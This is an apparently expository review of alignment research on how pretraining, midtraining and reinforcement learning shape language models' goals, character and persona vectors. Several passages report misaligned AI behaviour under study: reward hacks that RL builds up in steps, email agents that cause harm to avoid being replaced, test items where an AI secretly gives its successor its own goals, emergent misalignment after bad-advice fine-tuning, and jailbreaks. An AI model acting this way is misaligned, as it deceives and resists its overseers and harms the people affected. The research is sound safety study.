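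RL worked better when the reward gave partial credit. When the reward instead measured how close a response came to the quotation, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached nearly 50%. Another Qwen model initially solved a competition mathematics problem 4% of the time. RL raised that rate to 10% when it rewarded only the right answer, and to 92% when it also gave credit for five intermediate results. Clay and colleagues conclude that RL can teach behaviour that is almost absent at the start. In the mathematics experiment, however, they trained the model on only that problem and based the reward on its known solution, so they had far more guidance than developers usually have.

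RL may also go a long time without discovering a rare reward hack if only the complete hack raises the score. But if a half-finished hack already raises the score, for instance by passing some of the tests, RL can build it up in steps, and the hack's low starting probability offers much less protection.

### What RL takes from pretraining

Controlling what a model is pretrained on gives a stronger test of pretraining's role. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on several collections of mathematics problems. Each collection had its own style of solution, such as short programs or ordinary prose, so the team could tell which collection a model was drawing on. During RL, the models soon settled on one style and largely dropped the others, and most of the gain in accuracy coincided with this switch.

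Which style won depended on more than its starting share. In one small model, 62% of the solutions initially followed one style and 28% another, but the rarer style was more accurate and took over within one pass through the data. That fits the equation, in which a higher reward can outweigh a smaller starting share. But when the team doubled the amount of pretraining data in the more common style, that style won and accuracy fell, even though the initial shares were similar to those in the first run and the other style was still more accurate at the start. An equation based only on starting shares and rewards would predict the same winner in both runs. The extra pretraining must have changed something else, perhaps how readily RL could strengthen each style.

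A network can also learn to choose differently for different problems, which a single set of weights $w_i$ can't describe. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar number system. Working forwards suits puzzles that ask for the result of a series of operations, and working backwards suits those that give the result and ask for the starting number. When the model was fine-tuned on only one method, its accuracy during RL on longer puzzles levelled off at about 60% for the forward method and 50% for the backward one. A model fine-tuned on both methods, assigned to puzzles at random, reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method to use for which puzzle. RL never produced a third method, but it did make the model better at carrying out each of the two, provided that the RL puzzles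 were harder than those in fine-tuning.

### RL on unfinished models

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how much pretraining a model needs before RL helps. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and ran RL on checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, even though the RL-only model had seen none of the worked solutions used in fine-tuning.

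When reinforcement learning started from checkpoints before 10 billion tokens, success depended on the random seed. In one pair of runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training rewards looked almost the same, but one model improved a lot and the other hardly at all. On held-out problems, the weaker model earned only the small reward for using the right format. This resembles the toy model in which early samples determine what is learned, though Bansal and colleagues did not establish the cause.

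On harder competition problems, RL alone did worse than fine-tuning followed by RL. One attempted remedy, a larger model with 4 billion parameters, started from a higher accuracy but gained no more from RL than the 1-billion-parameter model did. The other, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining, made its gain from RL much larger, as one would expect if the extra text had made useful solutions more likely at the start. When 64 responses were sampled per problem instead of 5, the model learned more from each example but reached about the same final accuracy.

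Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. It often raises the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt but lowers the chance that it succeeds within many, which suggests that RL only makes the model favour solutions it already had. Bansal and colleagues saw this pattern when RL followed fine-tuning. When they applied RL directly to pretrained checkpoints, the chance of success within 32 attempts rose too, which they interpret as the model discovering new ways to reason.

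However, RL could produce the rise just by reweighting solutions the model already produces. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set with a probability of 2% per attempt, so that it succeeds within 32 attempts 48% of the time. If reweighting raises the probability per attempt to 18%, the model succeeds within 32 attempts 99.8% of the time. To show that RL had created a solution, an experiment would have to show that the starting checkpoint practically never produced it, as Clay and colleagues did for the film quotation.

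RL also left the model's scores on six tests outside mathematics nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. This is encouraging for the hope that good tendencies from earlier training will survive RL, but the tests measured ability, not character. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, in a pipeline imitating the training of o4-mini, additional RL affected alignment more than the midtraining documents did on tests unlike those documents.

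## Can an agent's goals be predicted from the order of its training?

In language models, reinforcement learning (RL) works largely on behaviours that earlier training supplied. An agent that starts from random weights gets all its goals from RL, so researchers can compare those goals with a fully known training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to reach one object in a maze and then another. The goals an agent had trained on predicted most of its later preferences, and knowing their order usually added little.

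### Two goals in a maze

Each maze is an 8-by-8 grid that the agent sees as a picture. It contains one coloured shape, which is the goal. Reaching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of −0.1. With three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), there are 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for three million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another three million steps, one on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents.

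Each training maze contained only one object, so these agents never had to choose between objects until the test, when each maze contained two. For every pair of objects, Brown and Young ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They also added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs.

An untested agent might behave erratically in these mazes. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ and assumed a Boltzmann choice rule:

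$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Under this rule, odds multiply. If an agent chooses a cross over a ring with odds of 3 to 1, and a ring over a plus with odds of 2 to 1, it must choose the cross over the plus with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers the cross to the ring, the ring to the plus and the plus to the cross.

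The agents fitted the rule well, although nothing in training rewarded them for being this consistent. Brown and Young calculated each agent's 24 scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would prefer in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This average also includes another 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

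The scores also showed that shape usually mattered more to the agents than colour, and that black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least. Preferences from earlier training persisted after the goal changed. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, training on the second mostly strengthened the preference for that feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

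### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these scores, called latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. The ten numbers form a vector $w$. An object's features form another vector, $\phi$, which for a red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere. The object's predicted score is

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w.$$

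The matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another.

If $p$ is the probability that the simulated agent reaches its goal $g$ rather than nothing, then $p = 1/(1+e^{-v(g)})$. The simulation changes $w$ by gradient ascent on $p + \tau h(p)$, where $h$ is the entropy of $p$ and $\tau$ is a constant. The entropy term keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient is

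$$\nabla_w = \big(1 - \tau\, v(g)\big)\, p(1-p)\, S^{T}\phi_g,$$

in which $p(1-p)$ comes from the same softmax policy gradient that governs a choice among fixed actions. The gradient reaches zero when $v(g) = 1/\tau$. By then the score of any other object $\phi'$ has changed to

$$v_{\text{new}}(\phi') = v_{\text{old}}(\phi') + \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_{\text{old}}(g)\right)\frac{\phi' \cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}.$$

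The term in brackets is how much the goal's score has to rise, and the fraction measures how similar the other object is to the goal. The same formula applies to a second stage of training, starting from the scores at the end of the first.

Brown and Young estimated $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$, 57 numbers in total, from the choices of all 298 agents. Putting their estimates into the formula gives the following contributions of three features to an object's score.

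| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.67 | 0.76 | −0.71 |
| Red cross only | −0.19 | −0.75 | 1.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.13 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

The third row reproduces the weak preference for crosses. After training on red diamonds, the agent already values red, so the score of a red cross doesn't have to rise as far and the cross shape gains less value. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A dog that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

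In the third row, a red diamond scores 1.86 and a red cross 1.43, so the simulated agent still prefers its first goal. The second stage raised the value of red, which both goals share, and never penalised going to a diamond. Under the formula, the same happens whenever the second goal resembles the first and still needs a higher score. In the model, a developer who wants to replace a goal therefore has to include the old goal in the new training as an unrewarded option.

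### How good the predictions are

To test the method on new training histories, Brown and Young estimated the 57 numbers from three quarters of the histories and used them to predict the choices of agents with the remaining histories. They also estimated the numbers from single-stage agents only and used them to predict the choices of two-stage agents. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes, where zero is a perfect prediction.

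| Method | Held-out histories | From one stage to two |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Brown and Young fitted scores directly to each agent's choices and obtained about 0.092, the best possible result with one score per object. On held-out histories, their prediction method therefore closes nearly four fifths of the gap between guessing and that limit, without seeing the agent's behaviour.

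An agent's earlier training clearly matters, since predictions from the last stage alone are much worse. The order matters less, because including it improved the result on held-out histories by only 0.002, less than the standard error. One reason is that half of the 96 two-stage agents had goals with no feature in common, and Brown and Young found no strong effect of order in such cases. They also suspect that their model doesn't fully capture the effect of order where it exists. The larger difference in the second column suggests that order helps more when the method is applied to a history longer than any it was fitted to.

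The method benefits from an unusually simple environment, in which Brown and Young chose the colours and shapes and so knew in advance which features the scores could depend on. They used one type of network and one RL algorithm, and trained each agent with a single random seed. The stronger effect of shape is a known bias of image-processing networks and is not evidence about other kinds of network.

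### Developmental cognitive interpretability

The maze study is the first worked example in a research agenda called developmental cognitive interpretability. The agenda aims to predict how an AI system will behave in unfamiliar situations by modelling how its goals, beliefs and motivations develop in training. Observing behaviour at a single point isn't enough, because different motives can produce the same behaviour in every test. The agenda depends on four assumptions.

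1. Behaviour outside the training distribution has some structure.
2. A few interpretable variables, such as the object scores in the mazes, can capture that structure.
3. Researchers can predict how these variables change from information about training alone, without examining the trained system.
4. What researchers learn from some systems also applies to similar systems with different training, and to new situations.

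According to the agenda, language models satisfy the first assumption in many domains, though they can behave very differently in different contexts and can pick up accidental correlations in post-training. It considers the second assumption demonstrated, because choice rules like the one above describe many language models' stated preferences, and because other researchers have found simple internal representations of personas. Nobody has directly demonstrated the third or fourth in language models. The indirect evidence includes scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data, but this evidence is weak because two models can have the same loss and different goals. The agenda proposes to test both assumptions by training language models towards particular character traits and asking them to choose between values.

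Even the mazes test only part of the fourth assumption. Brown and Young predicted the effects of new training histories, but always on the same 276 pairs of objects. They did not use the method to predict choices between objects absent from the data used for its estimates.

### A wrong goal on the way to the right one

An agent's goal can also change within a single stage of training, while the task stays the same. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent, the "mouse", on an empty 11-by-11 grid with a piece of cheese in one cell. The mouse earned a reward only for reaching the cheese, and a smaller one if it took a longer route. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

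The mouse typically went through three policies, with long plateaus separated by quick transitions. At first it moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. In the run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 of 8,138 updates. If training had stopped there, the agent would have had the wrong goal.

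This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent outside its training distribution but pursues an unintended goal. The corner policy finds the cheese whenever the cheese is in the corner, and also in the 29% of random placements where the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right. Together, these cases make up about 58% of training episodes. If a tester always put the cheese in the corner, the agent would succeed every time.

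Elliott and colleagues tracked two quantities during training. Regret, $G$, is the average reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy, and the grid is small enough to calculate it exactly. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, is singular learning theory's measure of complexity. Over 25 runs, $\lambda$ averaged 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third. Each transition between policies reduced regret and increased complexity.

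They also proved that the theory's trade-off between fit and complexity applies to RL, with regret in place of loss. After $n$ episodes, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the simpler of two policies if

$$\lambda_{\text{complex}} - \lambda_{\text{simple}} > \frac{n}{\ln n}\,\big(G_{\text{simple}} - G_{\text{complex}}\big).$$

The last two policies differ in $\lambda$ by about 203. If the simpler one had an extra regret of 0.1, the learner would favour it for about the first 20,000 episodes, and if the extra regret were only 0.01, for about the first 250,000. A simple policy with the wrong goal can therefore persist for a long time if its extra regret is small.

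The theory predicts the direction of the changes much better than their timing. The corner policy misses the cheese in about 42% of episodes, so its extra regret is well above 0.1, and an ideal learner should have abandoned it within 20,000 episodes. But each update used at least 9,600 episodes, so the mouse had trained on more than 19 million by update 2,000. Elliott and colleagues present their predictions as qualitative.

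The timing could still be predicted in a simpler way. Elliott and colleagues fitted a linear formula for when the agent switched from the first policy to the second, using only how often the cheese was in a random cell and how strongly the reward favoured short routes. The formula gives about 990 updates for the main experiment, and its error was at most about 9% across all the settings they tried, but they had fitted it to the same data.

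The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, may also reveal changes that a behavioural test misses. Elliott and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both perform perfectly. The switch from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking still often appeared as a spike or a change in slope in the estimates. The estimates varied a lot between runs, so this is not yet a reliable test for a hidden goal.

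### What a language model brings to reinforcement learning

The mouse and the maze agents began with random weights, so RL had to teach them to recognise objects and find their way as well as what to pursue. A language model already has concepts, skills and characters when RL begins, so its starting scores in the maze formula would be very different. If a pretrained character already earned most of the reward, a new goal's score would rise little, and RL would do little to build a new motive. Pretraining would then block later goals much as training on red diamonds blocked crosses. No one has measured whether language models follow such a formula.

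A pretrained model may also skip the simple goals that come first in the grid. The mouse learned to head for the corner before it learned to use the cheese's position. A language model may understand the intended goal before its first RL update, so the simpler policy would have less of a head start. Elliott and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, which their grid doesn't test, that for agents trained in many environments, gaining resources or control might be simpler to learn than a separate strategy for each task.

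A language model's goals can also depend on its prompt. In Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture of two characters, Alice and Bob, the answers depended on the label, so a single score for "answering" would not describe the model. Predicting such a model's goals would require scores for each context, or scores for each character and a rule for when each one appears.

Prior knowledge doesn't prevent goal misgeneralisation, though. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models with a reward that was correct but confounded with the answer's position. The models' choices became detached from their reasoning, even on unseen data. Further training without the confound reversed this change only unevenly.

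## Can pretraining data set a model's character, and does the effect last?

A language model learns characters from its pretraining text and carries them into reinforcement learning, so changing that text might give developers a better starting point. In small training runs, documents about well-behaved AI systems made models choose far fewer misaligned actions on multiple-choice tests. Much of this effect remained after ordinary post-training, but fine-tuning on bad advice removed it. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the documents need to appear early in training.

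### Removing or adding text about AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a keyword filter to remove nearly all discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced it with other web documents. They trained the third on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, and the fourth on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

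The researchers matched the documents to their test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, other language models wrote thousands of news reports, film plots and similar texts in which an AI faces that kind of choice. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

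| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect a lack of preference more than bad character. A rate of 9%, by contrast, requires a consistent preference for the aligned option. Adding good examples lowered the rate much more than removing the existing discussion did. Doing both lowered it to 4%, but this extra gain disappeared after post-training.

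In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added fiction with admirable AI characters instead of scenario documents, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well. This may be partly because much of a story is plot and scenery, but the scenario documents also resemble the test far more closely, which may explain some of their advantage.

### What survives post-training

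Post-training used supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. It improved the ordinary model but made the model pretrained with aligned documents slightly worse. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests, and the documents and test, which covered deception and power-seeking.

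The model trained on documents about misaligned AI ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Post-training may more easily suppress a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. But when the same kind of document appeared only in midtraining, the model ended up worse, with 45% misaligned choices, so a clear representation of bad behaviour can't be the whole explanation.

Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code left all the models about as aligned as before. Training on the aligned documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%, and accuracy on easy science questions from 85% to 74%. Each version was pretrained only once, so some of this difference may be chance.

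OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of these documents, then trained it to reason, with no safety examples. On Tice's questions, the version with aligned documents still did best, followed by the one with no documents and then the one with misaligned documents, but the gaps were smaller. On most of the chat tests, aligned and misaligned documents had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no documents. Average results on agentic tests did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AI in the text behaves. If so, the documents shape the model's character less than the multiple-choice scores suggest.

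### Why a better start did not prevent emergent misalignment

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their four post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. All four became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining text gave consistent protection. Kyle O'Brien, one of the team, later repeated in a forum comment that alignment pretraining had not helped against this kind of fine-tuning.

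The Bayesian version of persona selection gives one possible reason. Suppose the added documents make a malicious Assistant ten times less likely at the start, and each piece of bad advice is ten times more likely from a malicious Assistant than from a benign one. One extra example then cancels the protection, and these datasets contain thousands. Gradient descent doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but a changed starting point may still be a weak defence against many consistent examples.

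The team next tried to change what a model learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems as behaving badly only in a special research mode marked by this token. They then fine-tuned the 120-billion-parameter model on about 18,000 pieces of risky advice, with the token in the system prompt. In tests without the token, 17% of its responses to questions unlike the training data were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model that had the same system prompts but had not been trained on the documents.

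This shows that midtraining can affect how a model generalises from bad data. But ordinary inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad advice during fine-tuning, did about as well on broad misalignment and better on the risky advice. The new method also did not work reliably at 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning could bring the bad behaviour back even without the token.

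### Writing the Assistant into pretraining

Tice's documents describe AI systems from the outside. Minder and colleagues instead wrote an Assistant into the pretraining text as a speaker, so that post-training could select a fully formed character.

The researchers used a classifier to score each document for harm. They selected all the harmful documents and an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of the corpus. They gave a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model the text of each selected document up to a random point, along with a constitution, which sets out the values the Assistant should have. The model then wrote a short first-person comment on the text based on those values. For example, after a forum post on faking a doctor's note, the comment might explain why the speaker cares about honesty and cite the relevant article of the constitution.

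The comment went into the document at that point, after a special marker that later introduced the Assistant's replies in chats. The model learned to predict both the document and the comment. Comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text.

The smaller model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and the larger one had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion. At each size, one version received the comments throughout pretraining and another received the same comments only in midtraining. All versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, whose answers the Qwen model had written in the Assistant's character.

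The most demanding test used moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The larger model with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining version, and 18 points less often than a model with no comments. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other two favoured learning and creativity. Midtraining was enough for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

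At the smaller size, the corresponding advantages on the dilemmas were only about 4 and 2 points, so the benefit may grow with scale. But the two sizes differ in parameters and training text, and each result comes from a single run. The scores are based on the probabilities the models gave each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when asked to answer freely.

Most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared when the fine-tuning used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead of answers that matched the character in the comments. This supports the idea that post-training has to select a character before its values show. In another test, Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model trained without the comments never did.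 So the Assistant learned some of what the comments taught without any demonstration in fine-tuning.

The values also lasted better than the refusals. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all versions made worse choices in the dilemmas, but those with comments throughout pretraining kept their lead. On one jailbreak test, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both values and refusals. None of these models went through reinforcement learning.

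### Teaching the reasons in midtraining

Midtraining takes much less compute than starting again from random weights, and some researchers use it to teach a model why its developers want certain behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a pretrained model on synthetic documents about its model spec, the document that describes how it should behave, and then fine-tune it on examples of that behaviour.

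Their simplest experiment trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about different specs. Both specs described the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by the value of affordability and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first came to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The fine-tuning data fitted either value, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

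Li and colleagues also tested email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by causing harm. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, without midtraining, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. But with up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning alone caught up with the combined method in one of the models, so midtraining may matter less when developers have plenty of good demonstrations.

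In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions in which alignment midtraining fails. Their models assign trading crews to voyages, either by following the rules of an invented charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples instead favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

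This result is consistent with persona selection, because the thousands of ambiguous examples provide no evidence for either motive and the other 164 determine which one the model adopts. In chats, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

The documents also did not reliably teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. For two such rules, the model made the right choice 53% of the time, up from 19% without the documents. In a different model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning without written reasoning came next instead. Most of these results come from one run per condition, and Baines and colleagues note that AI companies may have better methods.

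### Content, order and amount

When added text changes a model's behaviour, the cause may be the text's content, its amount or the stage of training at which it was added. The cheese experiment isolates content, because both models received the same kind of training at the same stage and differed only in the value their documents described. Tice's aligned and misaligned documents allow a similar comparison, since each kind made up about 1% of the text throughout training.

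The effect of data order is harder to isolate. In other runs, Tice and colleagues added their aligned documents only during midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it.

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Share of the text at that stage | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 13% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 6% | 24% |
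| Short final stage | 0.5 billion | 50% | 1% | 15% |

Before post-training, the synthetic documents seen last had the largest effect, even though far fewer were used. After post-training, the model trained on synthetic documents throughout did best, but it had also seen 11 times as many synthetic tokens as each of the other two models, so its advantage could come from amount as well as order. The final-stage documents both came later and were far more concentrated, and the experiment can't show which of these helped.

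Minder and colleagues trained their early and late versions to predict exactly the same tokens, so the 19-point gap on the dilemmas can't come from extra material. But the early version learned each comment together with the document around it, while the late version had already learned the documents and saw them again only as background for the comments. This could matter, because in a separate test at the smaller size, removing the training signal from the harmful documents brought the score for following the constitution close to that of a model without comments. So the late version may have done worse partly because of how it learned the comments, and not only because they came late.

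The best time to introduce safety data during pretraining depends on how developers plan to generate text from the model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They added refusals, harmful text rewritten with warnings, and flags on dangerous passages, starting at the beginning or after 20% or 60% of training. With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models were safest when these additions started after 20% or 60%. Starting at the beginning worked best with a search method that uses the flags to avoid harmful continuations. A later start also means less safety text, but that can't explain why the later starts did better with ordinary sampling.

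Baines and colleagues varied the amount of midtraining text from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than the amount. In Askin and colleagues' synthetic world, a larger share of misaligned answers in pretraining made such answers spread more later only when the narrow training used a hard task. Doubling the amount of good text may therefore do little if later training contains even a few examples that contradict it.

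### When traits appear inside the network

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* examines 17 pretraining checkpoints of one model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, for directions that correspond to four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Timing experiments, by contrast, compare finished models.

To extract a persona vector, the researchers first get the model to write text with the trait and text with its opposite. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they describe a character instead. One prompt introduces Alex, who wants to cause harm, and leaves the model to continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. Another prompt makes Alex harmless. A judge model discards incoherent continuations and those that don't show the intended trait. As in Blank and colleagues' study of subliminal learning, the vector $v$ is the difference between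 two average activations, here those for the two kinds of text at one layer. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations as it writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the typical size of the activations, so $c = 0.5$ means adding the vector at half that size. If the new text shows more of the trait, the vector works.

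Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining (about 13 billion tokens). They may exist earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The evil vector approached its full effect almost at once, while humour was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that common and simple traits come first, much as a deep linear network learns the strongest patterns in its data first.

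Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the post-trained model, although later vectors worked better. After supervised fine-tuning, the same steering produced less impoliteness but more of the other three traits. Its effect on evil and sycophancy fell only after DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly more. Results were broadly similar for Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model, except that most of its vectors for evil had almost no effect after post-training.

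The researchers conclude that post-training adjusts traits that pretraining has already formed. The steering results support only the narrower conclusion that the finished network still responds to the early direction. Suppose the strength of a trait is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are activations along two separate directions, and $b$ stays at zero in ordinary conversations. Steering the model by adding to $b$ would still strengthen the trait, even though $b$ never causes it in normal use.

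A vector can also shift a trait even if most of it lies in directions that don't control that trait. The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, though this is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. If the final vector were the direction that controls the trait, a push along the early vector would still have about 30% of the effect of an equal push along the final one. But 91% of the early vector's squared length would lie in other directions, which may reflect the topic or vocabulary of the stories about Alex.

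To show that a direction causes a trait in a model's normal behaviour, researchers would have to find that activity along the direction rises when the trait appears without steering, and that removing the direction weakens the trait. The models that Tice and colleagues released would suit this test, because they differ mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. If the aligned documents reduce misaligned choices through a single direction, removing it should raise those choices from 9% towards the ordinary model's 45%.

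## Have predictions from toy models held in large models?

Some predictions from toy models have held in large models, though researchers have tested only a few. The strongest quantitative case concerns reinforcement learning (RL) and comes from Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, uses an equation from population genetics to forecast which behaviours RL will strengthen. This equation has the same form as the one for a choice between two actions.

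### Forecasting from the starting checkpoint

Reflection trained two specialised versions of Beam and then merged them. The forecasts concern one of these, the "alignment teacher", which learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. Its training used GRPO, which divides advantages by the spread of rewards in each group. If a behaviour appears in a share $\pi$ of responses and has an average advantage $\bar A$, each batch changes its log-weight by

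$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta\,\pi\,\bar{A}.$$

The constant $\kappa\eta$ describes how fast a particular training recipe learns. Suppose responses with the behaviour score $g$ standard deviations higher than responses without it. As in the two-action case, the behaviour's log-odds $L$ then follow

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $t$ counts batches. The only addition to the two-action equation is $\kappa\eta$, which converts the toy's units of time into batches.

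Reflection measures $\pi$ and $g$ before RL starts, using a few dozen groups of scored responses. It fits $\kappa\eta$ on one completed run and reuses the value for other runs. A behaviour should spread if $g$ is positive, decline if $g$ is negative, and stay as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) if $g$ is near zero.

Treating $g$ as fixed is an approximation. If only the behaviour affected the reward, the spread of rewards in a group would shrink as the behaviour became rare, and $g$ would rise from 2 when half of responses show the behaviour to about 10 when 1% do. In real tasks, many other things affect the reward, so a habit such as adding needless headings has little effect on the spread and $g$ can stay roughly constant.

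Under this equation, RL removes the last traces of a bad habit slowly, because a penalty acts only on responses that still show it. If half of a model's responses have needless headings and the penalty sets $g$ to −0.5, the share falls to 5% after about $25/\kappa\eta$ batches, but takes another $83/\kappa\eta$ batches to reach 1%.

### Results from 318 runs

Reflection also derives an equation for the average reward $R$:

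$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards among responses to the same prompt. To see why this spread matters, compare two models that each solve half of their attempts. One solves every task half the time, so its groups contain both successes and failures and RL can favour the successes. The other always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its groups have no spread, and RL has nothing to work with.

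For comparison, Reflection used a simpler forecast, the pass@k ceiling, which is roughly the reward the starting model would earn if only the best of its $k$ attempts counted. It indicates how far RL could raise the reward but not how quickly. A model that solves each task on 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32, but each group of attempts contains few successes to learn from.

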